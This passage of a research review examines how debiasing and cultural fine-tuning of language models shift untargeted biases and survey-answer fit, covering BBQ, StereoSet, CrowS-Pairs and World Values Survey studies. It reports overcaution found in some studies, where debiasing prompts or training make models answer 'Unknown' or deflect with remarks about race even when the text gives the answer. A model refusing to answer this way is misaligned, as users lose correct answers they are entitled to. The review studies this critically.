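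*BBQ* (2021) consists of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, including age, religion and physical appearance. In one story, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The question is who is a good preschool teacher, and the options are the man, the woman and "Not answerable". The ambiguous version gives no further information, so "Not answerable" is correct. The clear version adds that the parents chose the man because he had more experience and that the woman had many bad reviews, so the man is correct. Both versions also appear with the question of who is a bad preschool teacher.

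Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous and half are clear. A model that always answered "Not answerable" would get 100% on the ambiguous half and 0% on the clear half. Accuracy on ambiguous questions shows how often a model guesses when it shouldn't, but not whom its guesses favour, which BBQ measures with a separate bias score.

### Steering, prompting and editing ten models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used each method against each of StereoSet's four kinds of bias in turn, for a total of 160 interventions, and measured all four biases each time.

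All four methods differed from ordinary fine-tuning. Two steered the model by removing a direction from its activations, at either one late layer or the last five. The researchers derived this direction from contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is". The third method put an instruction to avoid the bias in the prompt. The fourth, BiasEdit, trained small networks to edit the weights of one layer so that the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations became equally probable.

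The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for the other biases in 31.5% of 480 checks. Much of the harm was probably a general loss of language ability rather than a trade of one bias for another. Average language scores fell in seven of the ten models. Targeting profession also made almost no difference to its combined score, which fell by an average of 3.16 points when the methods targeted profession and 3.20 when they targeted race.

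Three of the four methods also failed to reduce the targeted bias in most runs. The stereotype score fell in 35% of runs with one-layer steering, 42.5% with five-layer steering and 45% with prompts. Changing scores at random would do about as well. BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5% of runs, so it provides the best evidence of what happens to other biases when debiasing works. Its effects varied more than those of the other methods. It produced the three largest improvements in untargeted biases, but in one of those runs the language score fell by more than 20%.

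The largest spillovers, both good and bad, affected religion. Chand and colleagues suggest that Western texts link religion closely to ethnicity, gender roles and occupations, so that changing one affects the others. They also note a simpler explanation, that some parts of the test are very small. Only 78 items concern religion, so each one is worth 1.3 points. For a score near 50, the standard error is about 5.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the 976 items on race. Large swings on religion are therefore weak evidence that it is specially linked to the other categories.

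### Fine-tuning three models against gender bias

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender. They used DPO, a preference-training method, to train low-rank adapters for one epoch. Each question had one correct and two wrong answers, which gave two pairs per question and 7,694 in all. They tested the models on the remaining gender questions and on all the other categories, treating questions about transgender people as a separate category.

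Average accuracy across all categories, including gender, rose by 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Without the gender questions, the gains were 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points, so most of the improvement carried over to categories that the training did not cover. No category got worse overall.

The results for physical appearance look different when ambiguous and clear questions are separate. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

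| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 → 77.8 | 47.3 → 72.5 | 68.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 43.3 | 68.0 → 88.2 | 62.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 → 85.7 | 66.9 → 75.6 | 77.5 → 80.7 |

All three falls on ambiguous questions were statistically significant in McNemar's test, which compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability, but it gained 11.6 on race and 6.4 on age. Mistral and Qwen fell significantly only on physical appearance.

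Paraschou and colleagues describe this as bias spillover. Their figures show only that the models more often named a person when they should have said the question couldn't be answered. The researchers report accuracy but not BBQ's bias score, so the extra guesses may have followed stereotypes about looks or been split evenly between the two people. Under this report's definition, bias increased only if the guesses followed stereotypes.

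### How much of the improvement was practice at the test

The models had to reply with a single letter. Mistral gave a usable reply to about 90 to 95% of the test questions before training, depending on the category, and to at least 99% afterwards. This improvement does not directly explain the gains in accuracy, because the accuracy figures leave out unusable replies. Llama and Qwen also gave usable replies almost every time, even before training. The improvement does not explain Mistral's fall on physical appearance either, because its accuracy on ambiguous questions still falls from 85.3% to 77.7% when every unusable reply is counted as wrong.

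The models may have learned the rule behind every BBQ question, which is to name a person if the text settles the matter and otherwise to say that one can't tell. They could learn it from the gender pairs, whose stories are much like those in the other categories. Accuracy on clear questions rose by an average of 26.4 points for Mistral, 11.4 for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen, but on ambiguous ones it rose by only 2.8, 3.7 and 2.9. A clear question mainly tests whether the model will repeat what the text says. Much of the overall gain therefore probably reflects a drop in excessive caution rather than in prejudice.

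Paraschou and colleagues argue that the models did more than memorise a format, because training offered two options and testing offered three. But that difference is small when the stories come from the same source, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two kinds of learning. One useful control would be a model trained on similar questions about two brands of kettle. If its accuracy on race and religion rose just as much, learning the rule would be enough to explain the gain.

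The researchers also compare their results to Simpson's paradox, but that is the wrong name for them. In Simpson's paradox, a trend found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined, which can happen when the mix of subgroups changes. For example, a model could get worse on both ambiguous and clear questions but better overall if its second test contained many more of the easier questions. Here both tests had an equal mix of the two kinds, and the scores on them moved in opposite directions. Llama's overall gain of 3.0 points on physical appearance is the average of a fall of 14.3 and a rise of 20.3. The researchers are right, though, that the fall can't be seen in the overall figure.

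### Cases in which other biases also improved

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, trained models against gender and racial bias only and found improvements in many other categories. Their method, HEIMAT, uses sets of prompts that are identical except for the group they mention. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

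Here $p_i$ is the model's distribution over the next word when the prompt mentions group $i$, $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a model choosing between "nurse" and "doctor" gives "nurse" a probability of 0.8 for a woman and 0.2 for a man. The loss is 0.19. It falls to zero if both probabilities become 0.5 or both become 0.8, because the loss penalizes only differences between the groups.

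The researchers tested five small BERT-type models, three English and two French, on CrowS-Pairs. This test pairs a stereotyped sentence, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics", with a version that breaks the stereotype, in this case by replacing "trailers" with "mansions". As in StereoSet, the score is the percentage of pairs for which the model prefers the stereotype, and 50 is ideal. Of the 35 scores for categories the training did not cover, 26 moved closer to 50 and nine moved further away. For example, BERT's score for socioeconomic status improved from 59.9 to 54.1, while its score for age worsened from 55.2 to 63.2.

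Part of this improvement may have come from where the scores started. Of the 28 scores that began more than 5 points from 50, 22 improved, compared with four of the seven that began closer. Any change that weakens a model's preferences will tend to move extreme scores towards 50, whether or not it makes the model fairer. However, the debiased BERT showed little sign of serious damage, averaging 79.1 after further training on standard language tasks, compared with 79.2 for the original. The researchers also tried the method on Llama 2 and GPT-2, but reported only gender and race scores for those models.

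Rani, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Open-DeBias*, found improvements on BBQ itself. They trained adapters on 500 questions from each of five categories, then trained a layer to combine the adapters. They tested one multilingual model, trained on English questions, on a Korean version of BBQ. On physical appearance, a category outside the training, accuracy rose from the original model's 48% to 74% on ambiguous questions and from 74% to 92% on clear ones. Accuracy on nationality, race and sexual orientation also rose for both kinds of question.

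This is the opposite of what Paraschou and colleagues found for physical appearance. Training on several attributes at once may explain the difference, but so may the type of model. Rani and colleagues used encoder models, which select from given options and do not hold conversations. The original model in the Korean comparison had no training in answering such questions, so part of the improvement must have come from learning the task. Harm to other categories is therefore not inevitable, but these results do not show how a modern chatbot would respond to the same training.

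### What decides whether another bias rises or falls

One possible cause is overlap between the directions that represent different biases inside a model. Let $v$ be a direction of length one for gender bias and $u$ one for religious bias. Steering of the kind Chand and colleagues used removes $v$ from an activation $h$. What remains along the religious direction is then

$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h - (v \cdot h)(u \cdot v)$$

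The last factor, $u \cdot v$, measures the overlap. Suppose the activation initially has a component of 0.5 along the religious direction and 1 along the gender direction.

| Overlap $u \cdot v$ | Religious component afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Reduced |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | Reversed |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | Increased |

The same operation can therefore help or harm, depending on how the two directions relate. The effect also depends on $h$, so it can differ from prompt to prompt. Fine-tuning also changes directions that several subjects share, though it does not follow this formula.

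Direct evidence of such overlap between social biases is thin. Chand and colleagues infer it from the spillovers rather than measuring it. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured overlap between biases in which a hint in the prompt sways the answer, such as sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to think). The direction for one such bias had some effect on others, but each bias responded best to its own direction. If social biases behave similarly, their representations overlap but are not identical.

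A different explanation fits the BBQ results better. Training can change how readily a model names a person at all, without changing its bias toward any group. Imagine a model that names the right person in 60% of clear questions and wrongly names someone in 10% of ambiguous ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 75%. If training raises these figures to 85% and 25%, the model's accuracy on ambiguous questions falls from 90% to 75%, but its overall accuracy rises to 80%.

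Something like this may have happened with physical appearance. Before training, all three of Paraschou and colleagues' models had their lowest accuracy on clear questions in this category, as one would expect if they were especially reluctant to comment on people's looks. The gender training may have reduced this reluctance without teaching the models to notice when a story about looks lacked the information needed to answer. This explanation fits Mistral and Qwen better than Llama, which already guessed often on ambiguous questions. Testing it would require knowing how often each model answered "Not answerable" to the clear questions.

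Debiasing can also make models too cautious. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts warning about bias made models choose "Unknown" more often, even when the text contained the answer. Accuracy on unambiguous questions fell, while the bias score improved because "Unknown" favours nobody. Fine-tuning only on ambiguous questions, where "Unknown" is always the right answer, could have the same effect.

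One-sided training examples could teach a model to favour a group. If the woman is the competent person in every training story, a model can lower its loss by learning either to read the story or to always choose the woman. A model that has learned this shortcut will do well on similar stories but badly on stories in which the man is competent. It may also extend the habit to other groups, for example by always choosing the older person.

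### Overcorrection

Training can push a bias past neutral and into its opposite. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) calls this bias polarity reversal and designs its training to prevent it. Several of Lan and colleagues' models overshot this way. BERT's religion score fell from 71.4 to 43.8, which is closer to the neutral score of 50 but on the anti-stereotypical side. In CamemBERT, a French model, the nationality score fell from 62.5 to 37.9, almost as far from 50 as before. CamemBERT's race score fell from 53.0 to 41.7, further from 50 than before, even though race was a bias the training targeted.

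Overshooting is unsurprising in categories outside the training data, because nothing in the loss stops their scores at 50. It is also easy to miss, because when Chand and colleagues compared methods, they counted any fall in the stereotype score as a success, so a change from 60 to 35 would have qualified. Their combined score avoids this problem because it treats 35 and 65 alike.

Chatbots can also favour groups that people often discriminate against. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that eight models tended to decide in favour of gay candidates. But they did not test the models before post-training, so the preference may have come from pretraining rather than overcorrection.

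### Associations that remain after open bias is gone

A model can stop expressing a bias openly and still act on it. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions that Bai and colleagues gave it. They then adapted a psychological test of implicit bias, meaning associations that influence people's responses without their intending it. The model received a list of words and had to write one of two group labels after each. If $N(a, X)$ is the number of words from set $X$ that it gave to group $a$, the score is

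$$\frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

Here $X_a$ contains the words the stereotype links to group $a$, and $X_b$ those it links to group $b$. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means complete association. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science or mathematics. The score is $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

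Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also appeared in decisions. After writing short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial post and the white candidate for an executive post. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the gap between direct and indirect tests persists. According to *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models showed no bias when asked directly about transgender people, but mostly paired the word "transgender" with negative words.

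Bai and colleagues' results show that the associations survive post-training, but do not show that post-training affects them. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B and found less open bias but more indirect bias after post-training. When they asked directly whether, for example, "black" was related to "revolver", the share of biased answers was 49.6% for the base model and 8.1% for the post-trained one. When the models had to assign such words to "black" or "white", the share of biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

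The researchers propose that post-training made the model less likely to interpret "black" and "white" as referring to race. To test this, they inserted a smaller Llama 3 model's activations for these words into a prompt asking whether a hidden word meant race or colour. With activations from the word-assignment task, the post-trained model favoured colour, while the base model rated both meanings about equally likely. If the model does not represent the words as racial, whatever it has learned about avoiding racial bias has no effect.

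This mechanism also makes the 91.4% harder to interpret. English uses "black" negatively in many expressions unrelated to people, and the model's answers were almost the same when the prompt said the words were colours. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share of biased answers was 38.5%, which is below neutral. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. Under a narrower definition, much of the increase would concern colour words rather than race. Psychologists also dispute what the human version of the test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one view, that such associations reflect regularities in a person's surroundings rather than personal prejudice. For a language model, those surroundings would be its training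 text.

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller model to pay more attention to race. They wrote 431 questions that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, with answers that treated the words as racial, and trained a low-rank adapter on the first 20 of the model's 32 layers. Biased word assignments fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, slightly past neutral. Biased answers fell from 61.1% to 11.5% on direct questions and from 46.5% to 26.4% on BBQ questions about race. In this case, training against an implicit bias also reduced explicit bias.

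The training also made the model reply more often with a positive remark about race instead of answering, even when the text made the answer clear. The share of such replies rose from 0.7% to 3.7% with the adapter on the early layers, and to 16.8% with it on every layer.

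## Moving a model towards one culture, and what happens to the others

Training Bielik on data from Americans worsened its match with Chinese people but improved its match with Slovaks, although the data included neither group. Czolgowski and Iyasele offer an explanation, but their results only partly support it.

### Training on the worst-served groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested Bielik-11B and Qwen3-4B on 63 personas: 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American. For each model, they picked the five personas whose answers were furthest from those of real respondents. They ranked personas by the lower end of the distance's 95% confidence interval, because a small group can show a large distance by chance. Bielik's five were all American, and Qwen's were all Chinese men.

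The researchers then trained a rank-16 adapter for each model over three epochs. The training answers were the five groups' most common answers to WVS questions on subjects such as politics, the economy and family life. This gave 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. They left every question about religion out of the training data and tested the models on the importance of God, so no model could improve by memorising the answer.

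The table shows the average change in the normalised Wasserstein distance. A negative number means a closer match.

| Model and personas | Number | Average change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, American targets | 5 | −0.058 | 5 | 0 |
| Bielik, other Americans | 12 | +0.008 | 6 | 6 |
| Bielik, Slovaks | 23 | −0.032 | 20 | 3 |
| Bielik, Chinese | 23 | +0.077 | 3 | 20 |
| Qwen, Chinese targets | 5 | +0.082 | 1 | 4 |
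| Qwen, other Chinese | 18 | +0.085 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen, Slovaks | 23 | −0.001 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen, Americans | 17 | −0.047 | 15 | 1 |

Each of Bielik's five targets improved by between 14.2 and 20.8%. The average improvement of 16.8% equals about half a point per respondent on the survey's scale, while the Chinese personas worsened by 0.7 of a point. Elderly Chinese men with little schooling fared worst. Their distance rose by 251%, from about 0.125 to 0.439, or nearly three points on the scale. The percentage is so large partly because Bielik had matched this group well before fine-tuning.

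With Qwen, the training did not achieve its aim. Four of the five target personas got worse, by 13.5 to 24.0%, and the fifth barely changed. Only the Americans, who were not in the training data, clearly improved.

### What the average concealed

Czolgowski and Iyasele first checked for side effects by averaging over the 58 personas that were not targets. Bielik's average distance rose by 0.019 and Qwen's by 0.012, and neither change was statistically significant. Bielik's average changed little because the Slovak gains cancelled out much of the Chinese losses. A developer who looked only at the averages would have concluded that the training had helped five groups and left the rest alone.

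Including the five targets does not rescue the result. Bielik's average change over all 63 personas was

$$\frac{5(-0.058) + 12(0.008) + 23(-0.032) + 23(0.077)}{63} \approx +0.013$$

This raised the average distance from about 0.232 to 0.245, so Bielik became slightly worse at representing the 63 groups as a whole. By the same calculation, Qwen's average distance rose by about 0.018.

A measure of equality between countries would also have been misleading, because it would have shown an improvement that came mostly from Bielik doing worse for Chinese personas. Before training, Bielik's average distance was 0.173 for Chinese personas and 0.288 for American ones, a gap of 0.115. Afterwards, the averages were about 0.250 for China, 0.217 for Slovakia and 0.277 for the United States, so the largest gap had shrunk to 0.060.

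Before training, the five worst-served personas were all American, and the worst had a distance of 0.365. After training, all five were Chinese and aged 50 or over, and the worst had a distance of 0.439.

The planned significance tests did not cover the country figures, but chance is an unlikely explanation for them. If each of the 23 Chinese personas had been equally likely to improve or worsen, 20 or more would have worsened only about once in 4,000 tries. That calculation treats the personas as independent, which they are not, because they share one set of weights. The counts describe what this adapter did, and a second training run might have had a different effect.

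### Does one shift for everyone explain it?

Czolgowski and Iyasele argue that the adapter learned to push every persona's answers in the same direction. Americans are more religious than Bielik's answers suggested, so the adapter made the answers more religious. This made them more accurate for Slovak personas, since Slovaks are nearly as religious as Americans, but less accurate for Chinese ones.

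A small calculation shows what such a push would do. Before training, Bielik gave almost the same answer every time for some personas. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, for instance, 90% of its answers were 5. Suppose that a model always gives the answer $m$, and let $F(m)$ be the share of real respondents who answered $m$ or lower. If the model's answer moves up by one, it moves away from those respondents and towards everyone else. The normalised distance therefore changes by

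$$\Delta = \frac{F(m) - \big(1 - F(m)\big)}{9} = \frac{2F(m) - 1}{9}$$

Here is the effect of moving from 5 to 6 for three invented groups:

| Share of the group answering 5 or lower | Change in distance |
|---|---|
| 20% | −0.067 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | +0.067 |

Raising the model's answer brings it closer to a group as long as more than half the group is above that answer. Just over half of Chinese respondents answered 1, so on the national figures any increase moves the model further from them, wherever it starts.

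The formula could also explain the mixed results among the other 12 Americans. The five targets were the personas that Bielik matched worst, probably because its answers for them were much too low. The others started closer, averaging about 0.266 compared with 0.342 for the targets. For some of them, half the respondents may already have been below Bielik's answer, and a push that suited the targets would then have overshot. Checking this would require knowing whether Bielik's answers for each persona had been too low or too high.

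The same 12 personas are also a problem for the claim that Bielik learned how Americans of a given kind answer surveys, which the researchers base on its improvement on a question it had not trained on. An adapter that had learned something about Americans should have helped other Americans more than Slovaks, but the Slovak personas improved by 0.032 and the other American personas got worse by 0.008. A general push towards higher numbers accounts for both results without any knowledge of American culture.

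Qwen's results also fit a single shift, but an upward one, whereas the researchers describe a downward one. They write that Qwen's adapter pushed answers down because its data came from secular Chinese respondents, and that Qwen's earlier post-training resisted the push for the Chinese personas. But their plot for Chinese men aged 65 or over with a medium level of education shows the answers moving up and the distance rising from 0.637 to 0.723. Resistance could explain why the answers didn't fall, but not why they rose. An upward push would explain why the Chinese personas got worse, the Slovak ones stayed about the same and the American ones improved.

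If that is right, both adapters pushed answers up, although one learned from a religious population and the other from a secular one. The cause may then be the form of the data. The models learned to reply to survey questions with a single number, and a high number means strong agreement on some WVS questions and strong disagreement on others. An adapter that learned to favour high numbers in general would raise the answers about God whatever the respondents believed. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models. One test would be to repeat the training with every scale reversed. If the answers about God then fell, the adapter had learned a preference for certain numbers rather than a set of values.

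### Model size and other differences between the two runs

Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Bielik succeeded where Qwen failed because it is larger, with 11 billion parameters to Qwen's 4 billion. But Qwen fitted its training data at least as well, with a final training loss of 0.36 compared with Bielik's 0.39, so the failure occurred when Qwen applied what it had learned to a new question.

The two runs differed in much more than size. Qwen had different target groups and fewer examples, and its answers for those groups started much further off, at 0.53 to 0.64 compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for Bielik. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. Training Bielik on the Chinese groups and Qwen on the American ones would have helped.

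Each training example treated a group's most popular answer as the only correct one, whether 90% of the group chose it or 37%. This is a poor way to teach a model about Americans' views on God, which cluster at both ends of the scale, and it probably limited how far even the successful adapter could reduce the distance.

The test question probably made the side effects look larger than they would be on most subjects. The researchers chose the importance of God because the three countries differ on it more than on the other questions they considered. On a question where all three populations give similar answers, a shift in the model's answer would help or harm them all together. The experiment therefore shows that reducing error for one population can increase it for another on a divisive question, but not how often this happens across a whole survey.

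### Whether the damage grows with cultural distance

Side effects would be easier to predict if they grew with the difference between the target culture and the others. Czolgowski and Iyasele report such a relationship for Bielik, where the change in a persona's distance correlates at 0.57 with how far its country's average answer is from the American one. For Qwen, the correlation with distance from the Chinese average answer is −0.71.

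Both correlations look stronger than they are. The researchers used country averages, so the 58 personas have only three different values of cultural distance. The distances from the United States are 0 for Americans, 0.3 for Slovaks and 3.9 for the Chinese. The correlation for Bielik is therefore little more than a comparison of the Chinese personas with the other two groups. Slovaks improved more than the non-target Americans, which is the opposite of what the correlation would predict.

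The negative correlation for Qwen means that the target country was harmed most and the most distant population gained. Cultural distance alone therefore does not predict who will be harmed. The effect on each group depends on the direction in which the model's answers move and where the group's own answers lie in relation to them. Two populations that agree about God may disagree about immigration, so a group that gains on one question can lose on another.

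Some independent evidence suggests that moving a model towards one culture can also move it towards neighbouring ones. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activations towards Japan also made its output more similar to South Korea's and China's. The experiment steered the model as it generated text, without changing its weights. It therefore shows that the model represents these cultures in related ways, but not that fine-tuning has the same effect.

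### Adapters for one culture tested on others

A more direct test of a single shift is to train a model on many countries and then name the wrong one in the prompt. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained low-rank adapters on WVS answers from 46 countries, using the full distribution of answers to each question rather than the most common one. They then tested the models on other countries and questions, once with the right country in the prompt and once with a random one.

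The average distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct fell from 0.136 to 0.067 with the right country and to 0.076 with a random one, so 87% of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models, this share ranged from 63% to 88%. The models therefore mostly learned how people in general answer such questions, although these percentages somewhat overstate this because a randomly chosen country often resembles the right one. The models also learned some differences between countries, since the country's name mattered more after training than before.

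Here the shared part of the learning helped almost everyone. The same Llama model's distance for eight African countries, none of them in the training data, fell from 0.139 to 0.060 on questions it had trained on and from 0.126 to 0.080 on new ones. A common shift does harm when it comes from one population and another population's answers lie in the opposite direction. A shift learned from 46 countries is more likely to correct an error the model makes for all of them. Training on many countries does not guarantee equal treatment, though. Ziaei fine-tuned a model on twelve countries at once, and its answers kept 70 to 87% of the human spread for the Western countries but only 11% for Nigeria.

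Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures on World Values Survey data. They then tested every adapter on all ten cultures by having it judge whether labelled texts in each culture's language were offensive. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, only the Chinese and Spanish adapters were the best on their own culture's test, as each adapter should have been if it had learned its own culture. The Spanish adapter, trained on data from Argentina and Mexico, was the best on eight of the ten tests, including those in Arabic, Bengali and German. The Arabic adapter came second to last on the Arabic test, scoring 42% of what the Spanish adapter did.

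Before training, 21.2% of Llama's replies were unusable, and on average the adapters roughly halved that share. An adapter that taught the model to answer in the right form would have scored well on every test, whatever culture its data came from, so the results don't show that Argentine and Mexican values suit everyone.

Adilazuarda and colleagues summarise such results in a score for cultural distinctiveness. If $M_{ij}$ is the score of the adapter for culture $i$ on the test for culture $j$, then

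$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

One measure compares each culture's own adapter with the adapter that did best on that culture's test, and the ideal score is 1. Llama scored 0.76 and a Qwen model scored 0.92. Ten identical adapters would also score exactly 1, because they would all tie on every test. A high score could therefore mean either that the adapters specialised or that they hardly differed, while a low score shows that they did not specialise.

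Improvements on tests of cultural knowledge have the same weakness. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models on 12 examples of everyday customs from one Arab country and tested them on other Arab countries. They used a variant of DPO that treats the examples as better than the model's own answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 22.8 points for Gemma 2 and 17.6 for Qwen 2.5. Examples from Indonesia or the United States sometimes worked as well as Arab ones.

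Transfer this broad looks like the opposite of what happened to Bielik's Chinese personas, but the twelve examples could have taught Gemma how to answer the questions without teaching it much about Arab customs. Gemma had started at 34.6%, hardly better than guessing among three options. Two models built for Arabic started at about 70%, and the same training raised their averages by only 0.1 and 1.1 points. One of them lost 12.8 points after training on examples from Jordan. Knowing a custom also differs from sharing a value, because a model can learn facts about Jordan without forgetting any about Egypt, but it cannot give one answer about God that suits both Americans and the Chinese.

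### Language or content

A developer who wants a more Japanese model can train it on text in Japanese, on judgements made by Japanese people, or on both. *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), was an early attempt to separate the effects of language and content. They fine-tuned mT5, a small multilingual model, on the same passages from the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian. They also tried English news articles. They then had the model complete 237 statements based on the World Values Survey in 13 languages, choosing between two words such as "important" and "unimportant".

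Training on 2,000 sentences of scripture changed 9 to 43% of the answers, depending on the languages. Training on Wikipedia and news articles changed 7 to 35%, so religious content made less difference than one might expect. The language of the training text did not matter much either, since only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. The language of the question mostly determined which answers changed and in which direction.

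These changes did not reliably bring the model closer to the people who speak the language. After training on the Bible, its answers in Vietnamese agreed less with those of people in Vietnam and more with those of people in Germany. Its answers in Tagalog agreed more with those of people in all four countries in the study (Vietnam, Germany, Pakistan and Serbia). Choenni and colleagues also traced changed answers to the training sentences that had influenced them most. When two training languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. They conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause. mT5 is a weak model by today's standards and agreed poorly with every population throughout, so many of its answers may have been easy to change in either direction.

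Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, separated language from content more cleanly. One dataset contained moral judgements by people in Japan, and the other by people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each dataset came in both Japanese and English, with one version machine-translated from the other. Jinnai trained three Japanese models on each of the four versions, using DPO and low-rank adapters. The table gives accuracy in percent on the Japanese test for all three models, and on the English-language test for CALM2.

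| Training data | CALM2, Japanese test | llm-jp, Japanese test | Swallow, Japanese test | CALM2, English test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Japanese judgements in Japanese | 78.4 | 75.8 | 78.1 | 46.6 |
| Japanese judgements in English | 67.7 | 70.3 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Anglophone judgements in Japanese | 49.1 | 63.2 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| Anglophone judgements in English | 53.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 78.3 |

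For all three models, fine-tuning on Japanese judgements in English gave higher scores on the Japanese test than fine-tuning on Anglophone judgements in Japanese. Jinnai concludes that the content of the judgements matters more than their language. The margin depended heavily on the model, at 18.6 points for CALM2 but only 0.8 for Swallow. Japanese judgements in Japanese gave the best results.

The same training also had the worst side effect, lowering CALM2's accuracy on the English test from 75.4 to 46.6%. Neither Japanese content nor the Japanese language can explain this drop alone, because training on Japanese judgements in English or on Anglophone judgements in Japanese slightly raised the score. Swallow's score on the English test instead rose from 58.9 to 78.8% after training on Japanese judgements in Japanese, a larger gain than any other training data produced.

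A further experiment suggests that some of the gains on the Japanese test had little to do with morality. Jinnai trained CALM2 on ordinary chatbot requests translated from English into Japanese, using a reward model trained mostly on English and Spanish messages to select the better answers. Accuracy on the Japanese test rose from 55.6 to 72.1%, a larger gain than from training on Japanese moral judgements in English. Accuracy on the English test fell from 75.4 to 61.2%, which Jinnai attributes to a loss of fluency in English. General practice at following instructions in Japanese apparently raised the Japanese score a great deal, and a test of moral judgement cannot distinguish this effect from a change in values.

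Survey experiments further support the idea that content carries over between languages. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training on cultural data in English also improved the match with human answers when the researchers asked the survey questions in the target cultures' languages. When Cao and colleagues used the Chinese version of the WVS for both training and testing, Llama's average distance fell from 0.135 to 0.077, nearly as much as in English.

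When someone is choosing training data, the target population's judgements matter more than the language they are written in, and translated survey answers are a reasonable substitute when local-language data is scarce. The side effects are harder to predict from either the judgements or their language. A test only in Japanese would have missed CALM2's loss, so a model that people will use in several languages needs testing in each of them. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on English survey data, and its Chinese personas might have shifted more or less if the questions had been in Polish or Chinese.

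## What cultural fine-tuning costs in variety of answers and in knowledge

Czolgowski and Iyasele trained their models on only the most popular answer in each group. This can bring a model closer to a population on some scores while making it less representative of that population, because the training leaves out the answers of people who disagree with the majority. Cultural fine-tuning can also lower a model's results on factual tests, although part of that loss comes from how the tests parse its replies.

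### Why the most popular answer scores best

Suppose that 50% of a group choose option 1, 30% choose option 2 and 20% choose option 3. A researcher scores two models by how often a simulated answer equals that of a randomly chosen member of the group. The first model always answers 1 and is right 50% of the time. The second gives the three answers in exactly the right proportions, so its chance of a match is

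$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

The perfect simulation scores 12 points lower than the first model. It can never score higher, because the sum of the squared shares is at most the largest share. The normalised Wasserstein distance ranks the models correctly, at 0.35 for the first model and 0 for the perfect simulation.

The same thing happens with real survey answers. Ziaei scored models on 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from twelve countries. Predicting the most popular answer to each question for everyone was right 52.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Predicting the most popular answer in each person's country, which removes all variety within countries, was right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the 16 models tested. The 63.2% figure is slightly inflated because the popular answers came from the same data as the test.

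A model's answers can lose variety within countries or between them. If the model answers 2 for every Chinese persona and 9 for every American one, it has lost the disagreement within each country but kept the difference between them. If it answers 6 for everyone, it has lost both. The spread within one country is zero in either case, so measuring it does not detect cultural flattening.

### Six models and fourteen countries

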